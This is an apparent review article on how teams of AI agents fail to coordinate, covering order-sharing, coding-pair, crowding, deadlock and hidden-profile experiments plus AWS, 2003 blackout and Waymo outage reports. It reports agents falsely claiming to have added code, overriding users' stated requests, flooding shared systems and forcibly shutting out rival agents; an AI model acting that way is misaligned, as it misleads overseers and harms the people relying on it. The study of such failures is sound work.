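In the fourth setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One person in each group had a request that affected what the others could have. In one scenario, four colleagues had $92 for dinner. Darius, who cannot eat gluten, had asked in a note that the group not spend its budget on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes would be enough. An order that followed the note and gave everyone else a main course cost $91.90.

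Coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as talking teams, and silent teams rarely honoured them. In talking teams, somebody had sent the request to the agent that completed the transaction in 94–99% of completed orders and bookings, but that agent had received it in time in only 47–67% of cases. This was because agents received messages only at the start of their next turn, so an agent in the middle of a turn could place the order while the message was still waiting.

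This is largely due to bad timing, but even agents that had received the request honoured it in only 56–68% of cases, compared with 19–36% for agents that had not.

To test remedies, the researchers took runs in which Claude teams had failed and ran them again:

| Change to the failed runs | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
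| No agent can place the order while it has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row shows how much chance affected the results, since many failed runs succeeded on a second attempt with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages added about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. This block resembles a commit check, but it tests whether the agent is up to date, not whether the order is right. Naming a lead had almost no effect, because a lead can also act before reading its messages.

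In a separate test, the researchers put house rules in each agent's instructions, including one against changing another person's items without first getting approval from that person's agent. The share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' share. Of the edits that Opus 5's agents made to someone else's items against the request, 93% still came before any message from that person's agent. The runtime can enforce such a rule, or a budget, instead of relying on agents to follow it.

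Agents also made unsupported claims about users' wishes, health or circumstances. Opus 5, acting as the judge, found at least one such claim in 58% of runs by Opus 5 teams and 53% of runs by Sonnet 5 teams. The researchers did not show that these claims caused the failures, and again did not compare the judge's labels with human ones.

### The coordinator's advantages

A coordinator has everyone's requests in one *context*, the text a model can use when it decides. It never has to wait for a message or predict whether another agent will keep a promise. It can also read everyone's private notes, including Darius's medical ones. Friends ordering dinner might accept this, but rival companies probably would not. The coordinator's score is therefore best read as a measure of what the same model can do with pooled information, though many real groups could not pool theirs this way.

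Size is another obstacle. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, argue that one agent could not collect the requests of the thousands of people who may contribute to a large software project. Sifakis raises this objection, among others, to central planning in general.

The people in the experiments were also simulated. Scripts or language models generated their replies, and the simulated users did not notice problems and step in as real users might. The main scores come from computer logs, so they are more reliable than the labels from model judges. In the computing and release settings, the scores also depend on the value the researchers assigned to each piece of work. When the researchers rescored the same runs with different values but kept the order of priority, the coordinator still beat the team in nearly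 the same number of scenarios.

Paliskara and colleagues plan to release three of the four settings as a benchmark, MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents that talk to each other uses about 3.4 billion tokens, so few other groups can afford to check the results.

### Pairs of agents that write code

Programming is a useful comparison because automated tests can show whether two pieces of work fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add one feature in its own copy of the code and could message its partner at any time. The two copies were then merged and tested for both features.

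Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Letting the agents talk made no significant difference to their success, although some spent up to 20% of their steps talking. It did reduce how often both agents edited the same lines, but edits in different places can still rest on incompatible assumptions, which makes the merged program fail its tests.

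Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were not carrying it out. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for instance by reporting that it had added code when the merged program did not contain it. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner said it would go ahead anyway.

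The agents could not see each other's copies, so they could not check what a partner claimed to have done. The successful pairs were often more specific. They agreed on exact line numbers, or one agent offered two complete plans and asked the other to choose. Khatua and colleagues suggest giving agents ways to let partners verify such promises.

Newer models still have the problem. Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 155 tasks, each made up of two coding requests. They either gave both requests to one agent or split them between two agents that were not told about each other. Some tasks required conflicting changes to the same code, such as making a list sort ignore capitalization and allowing it to sort in reverse. One agent succeeded on 62% of these tasks, while two agents succeeded on 16%. On tasks where the agents' code had to share an interface, the rates were 86% and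 57%. Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap.

These figures do not measure how often pairs of agents fail in ordinary programming, because both research teams chose tasks likely to cause conflicts. Mediratta and colleagues also discarded any conflicting pair of requests that a simple merge could satisfy.

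The gap between a single agent and a pair also depends on the software around the model. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising teams of agents, reports a test on 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent alone solved 26 tasks, a pair without Relic solved 13, and a pair using Relic, with neither agent in charge, solved 28. The sample is small, but the result suggests that suitable software can recover most of the performance lost when agents work in pairs.

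Adding more agents usually makes coordination harder. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, so the actual decline was steeper. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical spaces, the average fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the strongest models were fairly stable.

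### Tasks on which teams do better

A single user can also split one task among several agents, and sometimes this works very well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed them. In the third, they debated as equals, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct contact between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and total amount of computing.

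| Task | One agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was close to zero. Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second studies company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A coordinator then combines their findings.

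Crafting an item takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to do the crafting, but only the third job was necessary. The team used much of its computing allowance on messages about the other two jobs.

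Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less room for improvement. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations. However, the data cover only six sets of tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the evidence linking a high single-agent score to smaller gains from extra agents was only suggestive.

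The equal computing allowance makes the comparison fair, but it also means that every message leaves less computing for the task. On average, a single agent took 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team with both a coordinator and direct contact took 44. An owner who gave each agent a full allowance might lose less by using a team. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Newer ones may score higher as single agents on many of these tasks, which by the 45% estimate would leave even less reason to use a team.

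## Experiments on crowding, identical choices and unshared knowledge

When a team does worse than one agent, the difference in performance alone does not show why. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that each gave groups of Claude models one kind of difficulty, such as a queue with too little capacity or a decision whose key facts were divided among the agents. Anthropic tested only its own models and gave few details of some experiments, but other researchers have studied similar problems in smaller, more controlled settings.

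### Crowding

In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that asked the system 30 times a second to take their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. A single program would need 22 hours to send that many requests at that rate, but ten could do it in a little over two.

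An agent that polls faster than the others may get the next free place, so each has a reason to speed up, and nobody is responsible for the total amount of polling. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted with less polling. The run is therefore good evidence that agents can flood a shared system, but it does not show how much work they lost by doing so.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested crowding with an exact rule. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut every agent's share:

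units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

More computing power always improved an agent's own work. The formula gives these results for one agent:

| Each of the other four requests | This agent receives if it requests 4 | This agent receives if it requests 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4.0 units | 5.6 units |
| 8 units | 1.2 units | 2.0 units |

Requesting 8 is better for the agent in both rows and in every other combination of requests. But if all five agents request 8, each receives 2, half of what each would receive if all requested 4.

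The agents saw a report on allocations and cuts after every round, yet some never lowered their requests. Telling the agents to put the server's limit ahead of their own work reduced the waste but did not end it. The waste came from conflicting incentives, which the reports could not fix. The researchers tested each set of instructions for only five rounds.

In another of their scenarios, agents competed by changing the order of a queue. Agents A, B and C each had to run a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage on one processor. The first 20 hours cost $30 each and later hours $150 each. Each agent began with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. An agent that had just completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

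In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, always to help C. When the power was free to use, A and C tended to take turns helping each other. They used up all 20 cheap hours and finished their jobs, while B could not afford to finish.

The alliance was unfair to B, but no other order would have finished more jobs, because the cheap hours were enough for only two. Huang and colleagues count the result as a failure because two agents took all of those hours. If nobody had changed the order, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours. That was too few for a second stage, and nobody could have paid the $600 that a second stage cost later. When the researchers charged $80 for each change to the order, A finished its job and C completed only its first stage.

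Agents that crowd towards well-paid work can also leave poorly paid work undone. In a third scenario, three agents had five rounds to divide the three steps of a project, which failed if any step had no owner. When the steps paid fairly similar rates and the instructions stated this rule, one of six runs failed. When one or two steps paid much less than the rest, five of six runs failed, because the agents put off claiming the poorly paid steps, hoping another agent would.

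### Why copies of one model fail together

In an early version of a game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another swarm had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could message each other.

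A language model's choice depends on the model, the text it receives and some randomness. Copies of the model that receive almost the same text have almost the same probability of making each choice. If one branch name has a 60% probability, about 18 of 30 copies will pick it. The name is sensible for any one agent, so testing that agent alone would not reveal a problem.

Copies can share mistakes in the same way. Suppose ten agents check a loading plan, and each has a 5% chance of missing a hazard. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten trillion if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if the agents are so alike that they always make the same mistake.

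Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for cases between these extremes. They studied trading agents, which should buy when an asset's price is below its true value and sell when it is above. Part of each agent's action does not depend on this gap. If that part has variance σ² for each of N agents, and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the group's average is

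(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In tests of seven models on 64 trading decisions, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Buying agents from several companies may therefore add less variety than a manager would expect, although the sample of seven models was small.

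Similar behaviour is useful when all agents should do the same thing. In a simulated market, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders that acted at random. But when every model received the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

When agents need to make different choices, being similar puts them at a disadvantage even if their information is correct. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides. Those on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. Eleven agents played, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

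A single Pro agent outscored the Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 points per round, a difference small enough to be chance. Six Pro agents scored 0.33 points per round lower than the Flash-Lite agents. When all eleven agents used Pro, each lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all used Flash-Lite. Eleven agents tossing coins would each lose about 0.25. The study is a pilot with one to three runs per setting.

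The researchers then gave each agent a private random number to break ties with its copies. This made the Pro agents less alike in two of three group sizes but did not restore their advantage, and few choices followed the number. Chong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ballestero and colleagues, which paired 16 models with copies of themselves. When the game rewarded players for choosing differently, the copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

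Agents given the same instructions can still come to behave differently. Anthropic told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 software projects and gave them a forum for coordinating. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. When they ran on Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the coordinating agents were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so using both methods found more than either alone. The coordinating agents also had little need to rely on each other's work, which made the task easier to share.

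### Deadlock between identical agents

Similar agents can also deadlock. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this with the dining philosophers problem, a standard computer science puzzle. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both forks beside it to eat. If all five take the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for the other.

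When all the agents acted at once and could not talk, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, probably because they rarely all did the same thing. With 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's rate is not clearly different from the random agents' rate. Deadlock rates alone overstate how well the random agents did, since three of the five models served more meals per step. The benchmark counts a run as deadlocked as soon as all the agents are stuck, although any of them could still put down a fork.

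Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Agents remember the last three steps | 85% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Instruction to consider what neighbours will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% |
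| Rule about which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |
| Agents act one at a time | 0% |

One round of messages is probably too few because all the agents announce their plans at the same time, so identical agents can announce identical plans. More rounds let them respond to the clash. The rule about forks told even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents with the left, which prevents the circular wait that every deadlock requires. The rule added one paragraph to the instructions and also produced the most meals of any five-agent arrangement.

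The larger group did better because ten agents are less likely to end up with all the forks taken and nobody holding two. Taking turns did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, mostly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. The models are about a year old or older, and the researchers tested most of the changes only on Gemini.

### Facts that a group has but does not use

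In a hidden-profile task, the facts known to the whole group favour the wrong option, but each member also has private facts that together favour the right one. Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind about hiring, investment and property, which they discussed before voting. Across 400 runs per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in groups using Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time in groups using the other models, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

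Four agents voting at random would give the right option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Most groups therefore gained little or nothing from their discussions, and some did worse than random voting would have. Together, the agents had enough information to choose correctly, but either they didn't share their private facts or the others gave those facts too little weight.

People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review which found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knows than on facts only some members know. Models other than Claude also fail in this way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports consistent failures on early hidden-profile tasks, which led its authors to build HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

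Teaching agents to trust each other more would be an unsafe remedy. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four informants, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 remained about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Agents can also disregard correct information that another agent has shared if they are told that a mistaken agent is experienced. Huang and colleagues had five agents pass a medical case along a chain. The second agent proposed the correct treatment and the third proposed a wrong one. In ten runs without further guidance, the last agent always chose the correct treatment. In ten more, the researchers told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced but might be wrong, and the last agent always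 chose the wrong treatment.

### Shared code and incompatible orders

In the full version of the game experiment, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes through *pull requests*, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version.

The share of requests merged fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

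Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, mainly because each agent worked almost entirely on its own files. This avoids conflicts but gives up most of the benefit of working together. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their requests while also doing a fair amount of work on each other's files.

Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and every swarm produced a poor game. The number of merged requests therefore measures how smoothly the agents worked, not how good the result was.

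In another test, three agents using the same model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. They did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. Some ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when all but one gave up, and others in a truce that all three accepted.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first shut the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Better information would have let the agents discover the conflict sooner, but the three orders could not all succeed. Only somebody who compared the orders before issuing them could have prevented the conflict.

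### A town where money stopped moving

A group of agents can also miss opportunities without any obvious trouble, which is harder to notice than conflicts like these. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Nepal with 762 businesses. The agents earned wages and bought food, and some ran businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers tracked every rupee through 91 runs, most of which covered two simulated weeks.

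When tourists arrived at 12 times the rate, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. But total wages rose by only 3%, which may be due to chance, and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. In a separate test, the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen days later, they still held 97% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

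This could be a large missed opportunity, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the researchers did not work out a better joint plan. Saving was wasteful only if the agents had something worth buying, and an owner whose staff keep turning up has little reason to raise wages. Owners changed prices only about 18 times among some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners of their options would have changed this.

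The agents failed more clearly at starting conversations. The software limited how many conversations an agent could join, and about 95% or more of all invitations failed. In one run the agents received an error message explaining the limit 3,894 times but showed no sign of sending fewer invitations. This resembles the polling in Anthropic's job queue, although here the designers had set the limit unusually low for the agents' behaviour.

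Changing the model affected every outcome the researchers measured, but removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. A short experiment would have understated economic mobility in the town, since only 21% of agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking in two weeks, compared with 45% in twelve weeks.

### Whether better models will solve this

The best argument for waiting for better models is Mythos 5's lead on hidden profiles and incompatible orders. Both tasks require an agent to consider what others know or want, and this ability seems to improve with general reasoning. The deadlock results are also encouraging, since telling a fairly weak model to think about its neighbours was almost enough for it to avoid deadlock.

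But progress has been uneven. Every other model Anthropic tested on hidden profiles scored 36% or lower, and in the game experiment Mythos Preview avoided shared work that Sonnet 5 could do.

Results on trading and the minority game suggest that more capable models may do worse when agents compete for something scarce. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports a similar effect for AI devices competing for a limited resource, though overload was close to zero when the resource was plentiful. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents sharing limited capacity coordinated no better than people or simple programs. According to Chong and colleagues, larger models in that study caused overload more often, but they also had different instructions, and each group had only three or four agents.

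Anthropic concludes that nothing suggests these failures will go away on their own. This conclusion is too pessimistic about hidden profiles, where Mythos 5 closed most of the gap. It is more convincing for crowding, because better reasoning does not change the incentives. On the server with 20 units, an agent that reasoned perfectly but cared only about its own work would still request 8.

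## Outage and accident reports from automated systems

Reports on real outages describe unplanned failures in systems that people relied on, whereas in all those experiments researchers built the setting and so decided which failures could occur. Most of the well-documented cases involve conventional automation, whose controllers also act separately on partial and sometimes outdated information.

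### How an old plan emptied an address list

Late on 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs from Northern Virginia. Many other AWS services depend on it, so they failed too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that manages DynamoDB's DNS records, which convert the service's name into the numerical addresses of machines.

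Requests to DynamoDB go through load balancers, machines that spread the work over many servers. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. AWS runs three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, so that updates continue if one fails. Each copy independently takes the latest plan and installs it at DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that other programs use to reach the service.

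AWS gives the order of events but no plan numbers. With invented numbers, it went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts installing it at one endpoint after another.
2. A meets unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile the Planner writes thirty newer plans.
3. Enactor B quickly installs plan 140 at every endpoint. It then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 140.
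4. At the same time, A reaches the main endpoint and replaces plan 140 with plan 110.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main endpoint was using that plan, so it now has no addresses.

This happened at 23:48 Pacific time. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, and no Enactor could install another plan until engineers repaired the records by hand.

Either mistake alone would probably have done little harm. The old plan listed load balancers that had been in use not long before, and deleting a plan that no endpoint uses is routine. AWS had designed each Enactor to update an endpoint in a single all-or-nothing step, so that two Enactors writing at once could not leave a mixture of two plans. But the endpoint could still end up with an outdated plan.

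The cause was bad timing, as with the double-booked crane. AWS calls the fault a "latent defect", which is fair because one company owned all the programs and could have tested them together. The fault was also emergent, because an Enactor working alone would never have overwritten a newer plan with an older one.

These programs followed fixed rules that programmers had written, and none was a language model. However, the failure depended only on the delay between a check and the action that relied on it, not on how the programs chose their actions. A language-model agent that reasons for several minutes between reading a record and changing it could make this delay longer.

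### Twelve more hours of failures

AWS restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. Other automated programs had gone wrong in the meantime, and some slowed the recovery.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The main endpoint lost its addresses |
| 00:38 | Engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records |
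| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnected some of AWS's internal services |
| 02:25 | Engineers finished restoring the addresses |
| 04:14 | Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the programs that manage server leases |
| 05:28 | Every physical server had a lease again, but a backlog of network settings remained |
| 06:52 | AWS's monitoring detected failing health checks on load balancers |
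| 09:36 | Engineers switched off the automatic failover that was removing load-balancer capacity |
| 10:36 | New virtual machines again received their network settings at normal speed |
| 13:50 | Launches of virtual machines returned to normal |
| 14:09 | Engineers switched automatic failover back on |

AWS rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers. For each server, management programs hold a record with a time limit, called a lease, and renew it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual machines that had already started kept running, but AWS's software would not start new ones on a server without a lease.

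When DynamoDB recovered, the managers began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the managers then queued more. This was a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted the managers, which emptied the queues.

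A third program then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new virtual machines started before they could communicate properly. The health checker for the load balancers brought some of them into service anyway. It removed working equipment when a check failed and put it back when a later check passed. This extra activity slowed the health checker, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Failing checks also shut down machines used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while AWS was still struggling to launch replacements.

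Judging by AWS's account, a single fact in the right place could have stopped each of these steps:

| What went wrong | Fact that would have stopped it | Component that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| An old plan replaced a newer one | Which plan the endpoint had at that moment | The delayed Enactor |
| The clean-up deleted a plan in use | Which plans the endpoints were using | The clean-up process |
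| Lease renewals timed out | How many renewals could finish within the time limit | The lease managers |
| Working equipment failed its checks | Whether a new machine had its network settings | The health checker |
| Failover removed too much capacity | How much healthy capacity would remain | The failover program |
| Lambda lost machines it could not replace | Whether new machines could start | The program that shut machines down |

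No component needed a complete view of AWS, and other AWS programs probably already held most of these facts. But the timing of a check mattered as much as the information it used. Enactor A compared versions too early, and needed to compare them in the same step as installing the plan. The clean-up had a similar weakness, because even a list of plans in use could have gone out of date before the deletion.

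AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test lease recovery at scale. The limit on removing capacity works even if the health checker is wrong.

### A control room without alarms

In the AWS outage, programs acted on old information, and engineers found the source within an hour. In the 2003 North American blackout, which affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, the operators did not know that their own information about the grid was outdated. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the blackout began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy operated the grid. A regional organisation, MISO,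 was supposed to watch for problems across a wider area.

When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines. Operators must therefore keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one line or power plant. To check this, MISO used a *state estimator*, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate the flow on every line. A second program then tested what would happen if a particular line failed.

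| Time | Power lines | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for one line |
| 13:07 | | An analyst had both programs working, but forgot to turn automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring company rang about a line that had briefly failed, and FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report |
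| 15:05 | First major line failed | FirstEnergy's operators got no alarm |
| 15:32 | Second major line failed | FirstEnergy's operators got no alarm |
| 15:36 | | MISO rang FirstEnergy to warn what would happen if the second line failed |
| 15:41 | Third major line failed | MISO's programs gave a valid result again |
| 16:06 | A fourth failed and the blackout spread | |

The first three lines all failed because they touched overgrown trees, the first while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Better tree trimming would have prevented these failures, but the blackout also depended on nobody responding to them. At 15:05, just before the first line failed, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. By about 15:46, the only option left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

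After the fourth failure, automatic devices disconnected lines and generators across the region to prevent damage. Each disconnection made sense for the equipment it protected but pushed more load onto the rest of the grid.

The most useful fact the operators lacked was that their alarms had stopped. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so a screen without alarms could mean either that the grid was healthy or that the software had failed. This is the situation in Heng's observation-aliasing theorem, and a regular test signal would have distinguished the two cases. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages that the servers had failed, but did not tell the operators. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

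Much of the other information was available too. FirstEnergy's system continued to collect accurate measurements and send them to MISO and the neighbouring company. MISO received signals that switches had opened, but its software did not connect these signals to the loss of a line. FirstEnergy's operators also received several warnings by telephone, but according to the Task Force, they discounted them on the basis of the outdated information on their screens.

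Better information alone might not have prevented the blackout, because it was unclear who had the authority to act. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it, although the Task Force found that MISO should have issued orders anyway. MISO and the neighbouring region's coordinator also had no joint procedure for handling problems that one noticed in the other's area.

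### Hundreds of cautious cars

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Unclear authority cannot explain the trouble, because Waymo owned both the vehicles and the help desk they relied on.

Waymo programs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A vehicle may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals in one day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

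Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests began to far exceed the usual number, and some vehicles waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself.

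According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This can be enough if vehicles need help at different times. None of the seven companies in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) disclosed how often assistants step in, so the following example uses invented rates. If each vehicle asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, the assistants receive 50 requests a minute and can answer 70. If 800 of the vehicles enter a blackout and begin asking every five minutes, requests rise to almost 200 a minute.

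Asking for help is a sensible rule for one uncertain vehicle, but all the vehicles followed similar rules and met the same unusual condition, so they asked at the same time. Copies of a language model may likewise all choose the same branch name. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, took a similar view in Fortune (2025), where he called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves.

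Data from one vehicle at a dark traffic signal cannot show whether a single light has failed or a whole district has lost power. Waymo could tell from the pattern of requests for help across its vehicles. It now uses this information to alert staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can also mark the affected area as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. Marking the area is the more promising change because it reduces the demand for help instead of only revealing it sooner.

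Clearing the stopped vehicles could also require a joint plan. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so one might have to move before the next could. Remote assistance that handles each vehicle separately may not clear them in the right order.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The people with the information Waymo most needed were therefore waiting in a second overloaded queue.

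### AI agents in working systems

Well-documented outages from 2026 in which language-model agents disrupted one another's work in a live system are hard to find. *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster*, a 2026 SiliconANGLE article by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, opens with a realistic but invented example. At 2:17 in the morning, one agent doubles a database's capacity, a second removes capacity to save money, and a third sends more traffic to the database, which fails two minutes later. The real incidents in the article are the AWS outage and two others from 2025, at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare, all of which involved conventional automation.

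At Cloudflare, a change to access permissions led one program to produce a valid but unusually large file, which another program correctly rejected for exceeding a size limit. The two programs had incompatible rules, and AI agents could plausibly have the same problem.

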